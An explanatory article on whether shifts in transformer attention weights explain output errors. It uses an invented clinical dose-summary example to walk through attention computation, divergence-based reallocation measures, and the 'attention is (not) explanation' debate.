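# Attention reallocation in language models as a diagnostic proxy rather than a causal explanation

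## How a language model turns attention into the next word

A language model uses attention to combine information from different places in a text. At each step of writing, it computes a set of weights over the text so far, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record and draw as a map. When the text changes, the map usually changes too. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such a change attention reallocation and treat it as a diagnostic proxy, a measurable sign of trouble that does not by itself establish the cause.

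In an invented example, a clinician asks a model to summarise a patient's report and state the current dose of a drug. The report lists a current dose of 5 mg and an earlier dose of 50 mg, and the summary correctly gives 5 mg. The clinician then resends the request with "current" mistyped as "currnet", and the summary gives 50 mg. The attention map also changes. At the point where the model writes the dose, weight shifts from the sentence containing 5 mg to the sentence containing 50 mg. Does the change in the map explain the change in the dose?

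The case is invented but plausible. Summarisation is among the leading clinical uses of language models, according to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a study of how changes in wording affect treatment decisions. Li and colleagues point out that a response can keep most of its wording while a number in it changes. A single typing error can also make a model miss answers it would otherwise get right. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models dictionary definitions ("a young swan") and asked for the word ("cygnet"), keeping only items that each model answered correctly. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token of each definition. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.86 in the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.93 in the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.95 in the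 27-billion-parameter model.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) calls each attention weight "a direct indication" of how important one piece of the input is relative to the others. This reading has some force in the generic model the survey describes, where the weighted average that attention produces can go straight into the output layer. A modern language model does much more processing between attention and the output layer, and an attention map doesn't show most of it.

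### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer design behind nearly all current language models, used about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. A tokeniser splits the text before it reaches the model, and a typing error can change where the splits fall. In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is one token but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". "Currnet" would probably split in the same way, so the clinician's two prompts would differ in length in tokens as well as in spelling. To separate these effects, Tsuji and colleagues built a second comparison set in which they split the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as the misspelled one ("y"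 and "oung").

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and its own attention weights over the text.

Tsuji and colleagues selected the 1.5 per cent of heads in the largest Gemma 2 model that reacted most strongly to typing errors. This gave them 22 heads, so the model has about 1,470 in total. Each head produces its own map for every prompt, so "the attention map" in the dose example must be either one head's map or an average over many, and the choice can matter. The heads that reacted most strongly in these experiments mostly spread their weights more widely over the text. Tsuji and colleagues concede that their method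 cannot distinguish the heads that help repair a typing error from those that the error damages, a distinction one would want when investigating the wrong dose.

### One attention head, step by step

Inside a head, the vector at each position passes through three learned matrices and comes out as three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that is collecting information. The key determines how well a position matches that query, and the value is what the position passes on if it receives weight. Stack the queries of all positions into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, and the head's work fits on three lines:

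S = QKᵀ / √d

A = softmax(S)

O = AV

Here d is the length of a query or key. People use "attention" for all three results, which causes much confusion. Li and colleagues distinguish the scores (S), the attention weights (A), and the content that the head has gathered (O).

Each score in S is the dot product of one position's query and another position's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a reasonable range. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from. The model also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that no token can use information from later text.

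The softmax then turns each row of S into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly 0. Suppose that, just before the dose, one head has only three tokens to score, and the typing error changes its numbers as follows.

| Token | Score, clean prompt | Weight, clean prompt | Score, with error | Weight, with error |
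|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 2.0 | 0.665 | 2.0 | 0.359 |
| "50" | 1.0 | 0.245 | 2.5 | 0.592 |
| another token | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.0 | 0.049 |

Only the score of "50" has changed, but the weight on "5" has fallen by almost half because the weights in a row must sum to 1. Someone who looked at A alone might conclude that the model had become worse at finding the current dose, when only the old dose's score had changed. S can also change without affecting A if the same number is added to every score in a row, because the softmax cancels it.

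*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, lists this competition among the limits of its method, which breaks each score down into interpretable parts. The paper notes that explaining why a head attended to one position may also require explaining why it did not attend to the others. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku receives a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, then a second sentence that breaks off after "Aunt", and continues with "Sally". Saying that it did so because it attended to the earlier "Sally" is, in the paper's words, "not a useful explanation", because it leaves open why the model attended there. The scores depend on the vectors at both positions, which earlier layers have already changed, so the reason for a weight usually lies in those layers.

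Content moves only in the last of the three lines, where each row of O is a sum of value vectors multiplied by their weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that the positions a head takes information from are separable from the information it takes. A mixes information across positions, while the value matrix acts on each position separately. Weight can therefore move between two tokens with identical value vectors without changing O, and O can change while A stays the same if the value vectors change.

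Some layers of some current models have no attention matrix A to inspect. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that linear attention folds the earlier text into a running summary, from which the model can no longer retrieve single past tokens directly. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses three linear-attention blocks for each block of ordinary attention, according to Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 model descriptions and lists 23 such hybrids, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only one model without any self-attention. Almost all the models therefore have attention maps, though in a hybrid the maps cover only part of the network. A more common departure from the original design, found in 96 of the 138, lets several heads share keys and values.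 Those heads still have their own queries, so their maps can differ even though they mix the same value vectors.

### From the head's output to a printed word

Another learned matrix converts the head's output back to full length, and the model adds the result to the vector already at that position. This running total is called the residual stream. Every head and feed-forward block reads from it and adds to it, so one head's output is one of many terms in the sum. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which these components communicate across layers and positions.

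Next, the feed-forward block takes the total at each position separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. This step moves no information between positions, and attention maps don't record it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents one influential interpretation, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second stores what to add when a pattern appears. In this way, a feed-forward block could favour "50" because 50 mg was the usual dose of the drug in the training text, regardless of what is in the patient's report.

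After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix and obtains one score for every token in the vocabulary. These vocabulary scores, or logits, have nothing to do with the scores in S. Because the stream is a sum and the last step is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can split each of them into direct contributions (setting aside normalisation, a rescaling of the vector):

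vocabulary score = part from the token's own embedding + parts from all heads + parts from all feed-forward blocks

This sum can be applied to the three-token head from the table. Suppose that "5" and "50" are single tokens. Suppose also that, at full weight, the value vector at "5" would add 1 to the vocabulary score of "5", the value vector at "50" would add 1 to the score of "50", and the third token would affect neither score. With the clean prompt, the head adds 0.665 to the score of "5" and 0.245 to the score of "50", a difference of 0.420 in favour of "5". With the typing error, it adds 0.359 to the score of "5" and 0.592 to the score of "50", a difference of 0.233 in favour of "50".

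Whether the dose in the summary changes depends on the rest of the model. If the rest adds 0.1 to the lead of "5" in both runs, the total lead goes from 0.520 to −0.133, and "50" comes out ahead. If it adds 1, the lead shrinks from 1.420 to 0.767 and the summary stays correct. This head has the same pair of attention maps in both cases. Both calculations also assume that the typing error affected only this head. If it affected other components too, the maps would be an even poorer guide to the output.

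A second softmax turns the vocabulary scores into probabilities, and the model then picks a token. *Failure by Interference* (2025), an analysis of why models make mistakes with brackets, describes the two usual methods: greedy choice, which takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. The method affects whether the model prints the wrong dose. With a lead of −0.133, and counting only the two candidates, greedy choice would always print "50", while sampling would still print "5" in about 47 per cent of draws. With the clean prompt and its lead of 0.520, sampling would print "50" in about 37 per cent of draws even without a typing error. A single pair of sampled summaries is therefore poor evidence that the error had any effect. Tsuji and colleagues used greedy choice throughout.

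The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation to choose the next one. Once "50" is in the summary, it has its own keys and values, so the model can attend to it in later sentences as readily as to the patient's report.

An encoder-decoder model, the original transformer design of Vaswani and colleagues, has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the source, and every position in it can attend to every other. The decoder generates the output and has separate heads for attending to the source. A decoder-only model such as GPT-3 has a single stack and processes the instruction, source and output as one sequence, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

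Li and colleagues tested a training method meant to make summaries less sensitive to altered prompts, using models of both designs. They write that attention weights describe how a model reallocates evidence across tokens or segments, but that its output "also depends on value representations, decoder dynamics, and the language modelling objective". In the dose example, the summary therefore also depends on what the tokens "5" and "50" pass on when they receive weight, what the model does with that information, and what training rewarded.

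## What attention reallocation is and how it is measured

Attention reallocation is a change in how a model spreads its attention over the input. It can happen between two runs, as when the clinician sends the request once with "current" and once with "currnet", or within one run, between an earlier and a later part of the output. To measure either kind, researchers compare attention mass, which is the sum of the attention weights on a group of tokens, such as all the tokens in the sentence containing 5 mg.

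Some reallocation within a run is normal, since a summary draws on different parts of a report as it goes along. For translation models, *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes a regular pattern in which attention moves quickly between source positions over roughly the first quarter of the output, then settles on particular tokens. Comparing two runs is easier than comparing points within one run, because the clean run shows where attention goes at the same point without the typing error.

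### The segment measure

The clinician's two prompts probably differ in length, so their attention matrices don't line up entry by entry. Li and colleagues get around this by grouping tokens into segments, spans that they treat as one unit, such as a sentence of the source or a clause of the output. For an output segment u and a source segment v, they define, separately for every head in every layer:

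C_uv = (1/|u|) · Σ_(i in u) Σ_(j in v) A_ij

The inner sum adds up the weights that output token i gives to the tokens of v. The outer sum and the division by |u|, the number of tokens in u, average this mass over the output segment. Row u of C then lists how much attention the segment gives to each part of the source. The reallocation for that segment is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between row u in the clean run and row u in the run with the altered prompt:

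r_u = JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here p and q are the two rows, m is their average, and KL(p‖m), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p_v · ln(p_v / m_v) over all source segments v. The result, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, is 0 if the rows are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, if no segment has a nonzero value in both. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same divergence to next-word probabilities. It prefers this measure to the Kullback-Leibler divergence alone because it gives the same value in both directions, has an upper limit, and stays numerically stable when the two distributions barely overlap.

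Suppose that, at the clause stating the dose, one head gives 0.5 of its attention to the sentence with 5 mg, 0.2 to the sentence with 50 mg and 0.3 to everything else. With the typing error, the weights become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The average row is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the calculation runs:

KL(p‖m) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0 = 0.0305

KL(q‖m) = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0 = 0.0288

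r_u = (0.0305 + 0.0288) / 2 ≈ 0.030 nats

A fifth of the attention has moved from the right dose to the wrong one, yet r_u is only about 4 per cent of its maximum. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so moving half as much attention would give about 0.008, a quarter of the value. r_u is therefore not the percentage of attention that moved. Published values also use different scales. With base-2 logarithms, the same shift would score 0.043 out of 1. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for detecting statements that a source doesn't support, takes the square root, which would make this r_u 0.17.

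The size of the output segment matters just as much. Suppose the clause has eight tokens and the shift occurs only at the token that gives the dose. The averaged row then moves from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.475, 0.225, 0.3), and r_u falls from 0.030 to about 0.0005. A wrong number is therefore easier to detect when the number is its own segment.

Averaging over heads can hide even more reallocation. If one head moves from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and another makes the opposite move, their average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in both runs, so the divergence is 0. Li and colleagues give no rule for combining heads, but it is safer to compute r_u for each head and then average the results.

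The total attention from a sentence to each segment of the input carries information about where the sentence came from. *Attention Flows* (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B summarise novels and added up the attention from each summary sentence to each chapter. For 63 per cent of sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was the one the sentence summarised. Accuracy was better than chance for every novel, but lower for the longer ones.

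### Simpler measures

Other researchers have used mass ratios, entropy and the overlap between the most attended tokens. These measures can conflict with r_u and with one another. Each row of the table below shows a different change to the clean weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

| Weights after the change | r_u | Change in mass on the two dose sentences | Change in entropy | Most attended segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
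| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.030 | 0 | +0.059 | changes |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.008 | 0 | +0.059 | stays the same |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.066 | 0 | 0 | changes |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.024 | −0.2 | −0.086 | changes |

The simplest measure is the total attention on the source, or the ratio of that total to the attention elsewhere. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for clinical summaries, scores each span of a summary by how much its tokens attend to the patient's record. A low score can indicate that the model wrote the span without much use of the record. The score wouldn't help with the wrong dose, because 50 mg is also in the record, and attention that moves from one sentence of the record to another leaves the total unchanged. AgenticSum therefore also checks separately whether the record supports each span.

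Entropy measures how widely attention spreads. It is the sum of −a · ln(a) over the weights a, and is highest when all weights are equal. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, divided the entropy at each position by the maximum possible there, then subtracted the value for clean text from the value for altered text. They did this for all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model, with six kinds of alteration. Under typing errors, heads that normally attend to the previous token tended towards more concentrated attention than other heads (a rank correlation of −0.22), while heads that continue repeated sequences tended the other way (0.31). Both correlations were stronger when the words were shuffled (−0.67 and 0.61). Entropy can therefore show that heads react differently to the same alteration, but not where the attention went. In the third row of the table, the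 two dose sentences swap weights and the entropy does not change.

A third approach tracks only which tokens receive the most attention. *FOVEA* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2026) takes the 16 image tokens with the highest weights at each step and computes the Jaccard distance between neighbouring steps, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct tokens across both sets that the sets share. The distance was larger late in the output than early on in 54 of 98 samples, close to the half expected by chance. As Zhu and colleagues note, the measure does not capture changes in weight within the top 16. A tiny change in weight can also make the distance jump by swapping two tokens near the cut-off.

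The Kullback-Leibler divergence is more informative when paired with a rank correlation over the most attended tokens, as in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026). A high divergence shows that the attention weights have changed, and the correlation shows whether the order of those tokens has changed too. The study compared models trained on clean data with models trained on corrupted data, using the same clean test texts for both. Attention changed very little by either measure, even where performance fell sharply. For example, when 40 per cent of training labels were flipped, a small Qwen2 model's accuracy at judging reviews fell from 94 to 58 per cent. Small attention changes therefore do not guarantee small output changes, at least when training causes them.

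For the dose, the most useful measure to use alongside r_u is the difference in attention mass on each segment between the clean and altered runs. The first and last rows of the table have similar divergences, 0.030 and 0.024, but the sentence with 50 mg gains attention in the first and loses half of its attention in the last. The divergence also stays the same if the two runs are swapped, so it can't distinguish a typing error that draws attention to the wrong dose from one that draws attention away from it.

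### Attention outside the segments

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares probability distributions, whose entries sum to 1. Li and colleagues treat each row of C as a rough distribution over the source segments, which is valid only if the segments cover every token that receives attention. In a decoder-only model, output tokens can also attend to the instruction, formatting markers and the text generated so far. Much of the attention goes to attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of the text that receive high attention whatever their content. *FocuSFT* (2026) attributes sinks to the first tokens being the only ones visible from every later position, which makes them a convenient place for surplus attention. It found that a model with standard fine-tuning put only 13.5 per cent of its attention on the content of its context.

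One remedy is to renormalise, which means dividing each row by its total. Another is to add an entry for all the remaining attention. Matys and colleagues chose the second because renormalising discards how much attention the passage received. The choice can change r_u a great deal. Suppose the three segments of the worked example make up the whole report, which receives 13.5 per cent of the attention in both runs, and the proportions within it shift as before. Then r_u is still 0.030 with renormalisation, but 0.004 with a leftover entry. If the report's share halves instead, and the proportions within it stay the same, r_u is 0 with renormalisation and about 0.006 with a leftover entry.

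Renormalised rows are more informative for the mix-up between two doses, since the concern is how the head divides its attention within the report. The leftover entry is essential when a summary has stopped drawing on the report at all. Reporting both takes almost no extra work.

### Matching the two runs

The measure compares row u in one run with row u in the other, so both runs must contain the same output segment. If the model writes freely, the clause that states the dose differs between runs. One summary says 5 mg and the other 50 mg, perhaps in a different place and in different words. The usual solution is teacher forcing, in which the researcher feeds the model the same fixed text in both runs instead of letting it continue from its own output. Li and colleagues do this in training, using the same reference summary for the clean and the altered input. A researcher could likewise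 add "The current dose is" after each of the clinician's prompts and compare the attention at that point.

Teacher forcing also allows comparisons at every position. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares next-word probabilities this way and records both the mean and the largest divergence over the text. Recording both would also suit attention, because a change at a single dose token hardly affects the mean over a long summary.

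In a decoder-only model, the attention that leads to a token is in the row for the position before it. When the model chooses between "5" and "50", the relevant row is the one at "is", since the row at "5" exists only after "5" is in the text. Matys and colleagues deliberately use the later row, reasoning that a token can affect the attention map only once it exists. That makes sense for judging a finished token, but using the later row to study what preceded the choice would be an off-by-one error.

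On the source side, segments make matching easier but don't remove the problem. Chan and colleagues cut their clean and altered texts to 128 tokens each, and point out that this makes the matrices the same size but doesn't pair up the tokens. Segments help because a sentence remains one segment whether "current" takes up one token or two. If a paraphrase merges two sentences, however, someone has to decide which old segment corresponds to which new one.

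### Longer texts

Attention on the source falls as the output grows, even if the model treats the source no differently, because every new token takes a share of the same total. If a source has n tokens, the model has generated g tokens, and every source token scores Δ higher than every generated one, the mass on the source is:

n / (n + g · e^(−Δ))

With equal scores (Δ = 0), a source of 100 tokens receives 80 per cent of the attention after 25 generated tokens and 50 per cent after 100. To keep it at 80 per cent after 100, its scores would have to be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than those of the generated text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this decline dilution. *SharpDraft* (2026), which is about speeding up long outputs, also separates the number of competing tokens from the contrast between their scores, since either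 can lower the attention on the tokens that matter.

A falling share of attention is thus weak evidence that a model is relying less on its source. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026) shows how to correct for dilution by the generated text. When a model extracted data points from 50 real charts, its attention to the image fell as the output grew in every case. To exclude the generated text, the researchers divided attention to the image by attention to the whole prompt. This ratio fell for 38 of the 50 charts, so the apparent decline in the other 12 could be due to dilution alone.

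The same correction changes the reading of a result from autonomous driving. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a direction with one that chooses first and explains afterwards, and reports that attention shifts back to the camera image when the decision comes first. In a model trained to do both, the image's share of attention rose from 21.5 to 29.1 per cent. But the share on generated text fell from 45.5 to 23.7 per cent, as expected when there is less of it to attend to. As a fraction of the attention on image and prompt together, the image went from 39 to 38 per cent. For two separately trained models, this fraction rose from 34 to 39 per cent, a much smaller change than the rise in the raw share from 18.0 to 30.2 per cent.

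Matys and colleagues handle dilution by also giving their detector the passage's length as a fraction of the total length at each step. Some models have attention mechanisms that counter it. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one method that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and another that adds a learned constant to the softmax's denominator. With the second method, the token weights no longer sum to 1, so r_u needs a leftover entry even if the segments cover the whole text.

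Dilution is less of a problem between two runs if they share a teacher-forced output and have prompts of similar length. "Currnet" adds perhaps one token to the clinician's request, which is negligible. A paraphrase that doubles the length of the prompt can dilute attention enough to affect the comparison.

### What Li and colleagues tested

Li and colleagues defined r_u but did not measure it. Computing attention matrices for every layer, head and alteration during training would have taken a lot of compute, and they feared it would be unstable. Instead, they penalised the size of the changes that fine-tuning makes to the query and key matrices, because they expected the size of those changes to influence reallocation.

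They fine-tuned their models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a correction BAᵀ from two much narrower matrices, A and B. If an altered prompt changes the vectors entering a layer by ε, the queries change by εW₀ + εBAᵀ. Fine-tuning cannot change the first term, but a smaller correction shrinks the second. The penalty is therefore the product ‖B‖·‖A‖, summed over the query and key corrections in all layers, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

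To justify this, the paper sketches an upper bound on the change in C, with one part for the altered input and another that grows with the size of the corrections. But lowering the bound doesn't necessarily reduce the change itself. A model without fine-tuning would have a penalty of 0 and could still shift its attention from 5 mg to 50 mg. The penalty also leaves out the value matrices, although Li and colleagues' own approximation splits the change in what a segment gathers into a part due to attention and a part due to values.

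The full method, S²R², combines the penalty with the ordinary training objective and a second term. This second term compares the meaning of output segments and gives extra weight to those that drift most. The main experiments compared S²R² with R3F and SMART, two earlier methods that penalise changes over the whole output. The altered inputs were news articles with letters swapped and words deleted, with words replaced by synonyms, or with the text paraphrased. The results below are for BART-base, a small encoder-decoder model, on the CNN/DailyMail news collection (lower is better throughout).

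| Measure | S²R² | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality, typing errors and deletions | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0949 |
| Loss of quality, synonyms | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0613 |
| Loss of quality, paraphrase | 0.0057 | 0.0176 | 0.0872 |
| Loss of quality, reported average | 0.0012 | 0.0064 | 0.0811 |
| Change in meaning, average | 0.1956 | 0.1817 | 0.6238 |
| Share of words edited, average | 0.4038 | 0.3873 | 0.7591 |
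| Combined risk score | 0.1966 | 0.1821 | 0.5831 |
| Size of the LoRA changes | 78.0 | 202.6 | 233.6 |

Quality loss is the relative drop in ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. S²R² beat R3F on every measure, but SMART beat S²R² on synonyms, average change in meaning, the share of words edited and the combined score. S²R² beat SMART most clearly on the size of the LoRA changes, which is close to what the S²R² penalty directly reduces.

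The average loss of 0.0012 also doesn't match the three values listed for S²R², which have a mean of 0.0026. An average of 0.0012 would result if the first two values were really small gains with their minus signs removed, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. The paper reports an 81 per cent reduction compared with SMART, but the listed magnitudes for both methods give a reduction of about 60 per cent.

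Results on other datasets were mixed. On XSum, another news collection, SMART lost less quality on average (0.0125 against 0.0185), but the combined scores were almost equal. S²R² did best on material it had not seen in training. When the models were fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and tested on biomedical articles, S²R² had a combined score of 0.194, compared with 0.333 for SMART and 0.577 for R3F.

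These figures don't measure whether attention moved less. The better transfer could come from the segment comparison, the smaller LoRA changes or both, and the smaller changes could help for reasons unrelated to attention. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to measure reallocation directly and to test versions of the method that use only the segment comparison or only the penalty.

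## What it would take for attention to explain an output

Li and colleagues left measuring reallocation for later. Measuring it would show that attention moved, but not that the move caused the error. "Attention explains the wrong dose" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the dose example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention changed | The sentence with 50 mg gains attention mass after the typing error | Attention weights from both runs |
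| The change predicts an error | Summaries with a shift like this are wrong more often than others | Many summaries, checked for errors without looking at attention |
| Altering attention would alter the output | Putting the clean weights back changes the dose | An intervention on the weights |
| Attention is why the output came out as it did | The typing error produced 50 mg mainly by moving attention | Interventions on attention and on everything else the error disturbed |

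Attention can affect the dose without being the main reason the dose is wrong. When the typing error changed the weights of the three-token head in the earlier example, that head's contribution to the answer margin (the score of "5" minus the score of "50") fell by 0.653. Suppose the typing error also disturbed other parts of the model, so that the total margin fell from 0.520 to −1.000. Restoring the head's clean weights would raise the margin to −0.347. The summary would still give 50 mg, because the head accounts for only 43 per cent of the fall.

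### Barometers and causes

A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure produces both. Papineau (1978) contrasts the barometer's fall with the condensation of water vapour. Both follow the drop in pressure and precede the rain. But the rain would have come even if the barometer hadn't fallen, and it wouldn't have come without condensation.

In the dose example, the typing error corresponds to the drop in pressure, and the attention shift could be like either the barometer or the condensation. One way to find out is to intervene. For the barometer, that would mean holding the needle still and seeing whether it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories of causation that use this idea. In the more recent theories, an intervention is a suitable cause from outside the system, whether or not a person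 brings it about.

The barometer comparison fails in one respect, because a barometer doesn't affect the weather but attention weights help compute the model's output. Each head multiplies its value vectors by them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's whole computation as a causal graph from input to output, with attention heads among its components. Attention weights can therefore be causes, but observing a change in them doesn't show how large its effect is. The effect may be zero or too small to change the dose.

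Even if A causes B and B causes C, A may not cause C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

A typing error could work in the same way. Suppose it disrupts processing in one part of the model, and a later head compensates by attending more to the sentence with 5 mg. The model's correct answer now depends on that shift, which depends on the typing error, even though the model would also have answered 5 mg on the clean prompt. The shift helps correct the disruption, so a large shift in a head's attention is not by itself a sign of harm.

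### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An attention map that highlights 50 mg beside a summary stating 50 mg is very plausible, but it would be just as convincing if the error had come from a feed-forward block that favours the usual dose.

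An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would signal correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Similarly, attention maps might help a clinician catch more errors even if the maps misrepresented how those errors arose.

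Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor the correct answers. If a model gives a wrong dose, a faithful explanation has to describe how it arrived at that dose, but people tend to judge the explanation by what the model should have done. Researchers still haven't agreed on a test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models.

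### The argument against attention

The best-known case against attention as a faithful explanation comes from Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*. It has two premises:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
2. If attention weights explain a prediction, a very different set of weights should produce a different prediction.

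Jain and Wallace found that neither expectation was consistently met, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

Their main models were recurrent classifiers, not text generators. Each used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every word. A single attention layer then averaged the hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a label or a short answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage.

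Jain and Wallace tested how well attention weights agree with two other measures of a word's importance. The first was the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word when the attention weights stay fixed. The second was leave-one-out, the change in the output when a word is removed. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that two measures put 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

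| Comparison | Lowest mean τ | Highest mean τ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients, LSTM | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Attention and gradients, no mixing between words | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The last row is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention. Its agreement is much better, which suggests that mixing information between words is a large part of the problem. In an LSTM, the hidden state at "waste" also carries information about the surrounding words, so the attention weight on that state is not a weight on the word alone.

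Irrelevant words could also lower τ, since their ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace accept this but point out that such noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on one language-inference dataset. Jain and Wallace also say that neither measure is the ground truth and that nobody has established how high a correlation should be.

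To test the other premise, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. First, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the model gave a firmly negative score of 0.01. Shuffling changed that score by a median of only 0.006. The changes were also small for many other texts, even where one word had received a large share of the attention.

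They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

maximise JS(α′, α) while TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) ≤ ε

Here α and α′ are the original and new weights, and JS is the same divergence as in r_u. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of output probabilities. The limit ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the review above, weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" produced almost the same score.

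The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model had recognised diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed its prediction, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, such as a direct mention of the disease, determine the prediction in these cases. The dose example is closer to these cases than to a film review, since only a few tokens in the report state a dose.

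### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing. They offered their own test of whether attention weights are useful, but aimed most of their criticism at the experiments with alternative weights.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first objects that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model, because the parameters that compute them are learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace separated the weights from the component that computes them and searched for a new set of weights for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the weights they found.

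The other objection is that an output can have more than one explanation. An average IMDb film review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number. The attention weights must sum to 1, so 178 of them can vary freely. Keeping the output fixed leaves 177 degrees of freedom, as long as no weight becomes negative. Alternative weights that give the same output are therefore almost certain to exist, but they may not lie as far from the originals as those Jain and Wallace found.

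Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that a causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, one that changes a single variable and holds the other relevant ones fixed. They think that no such intervention is possible for attention because it depends on all the layers before it, and that attention therefore cannot be a causal explanation by definition.

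Jain and Wallace replaced a model's attention weights while holding its hidden states fixed, and Mueller points out that researchers have complete control over a network's computation. But the result of such an intervention is hard to interpret, because weights and hidden states that never occur together in normal use may produce behaviour that the model never normally shows. The intervention measures the direct effect of the weights, but not how the model would behave if it had arrived at those weights by itself.

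### Four tests of learned attention

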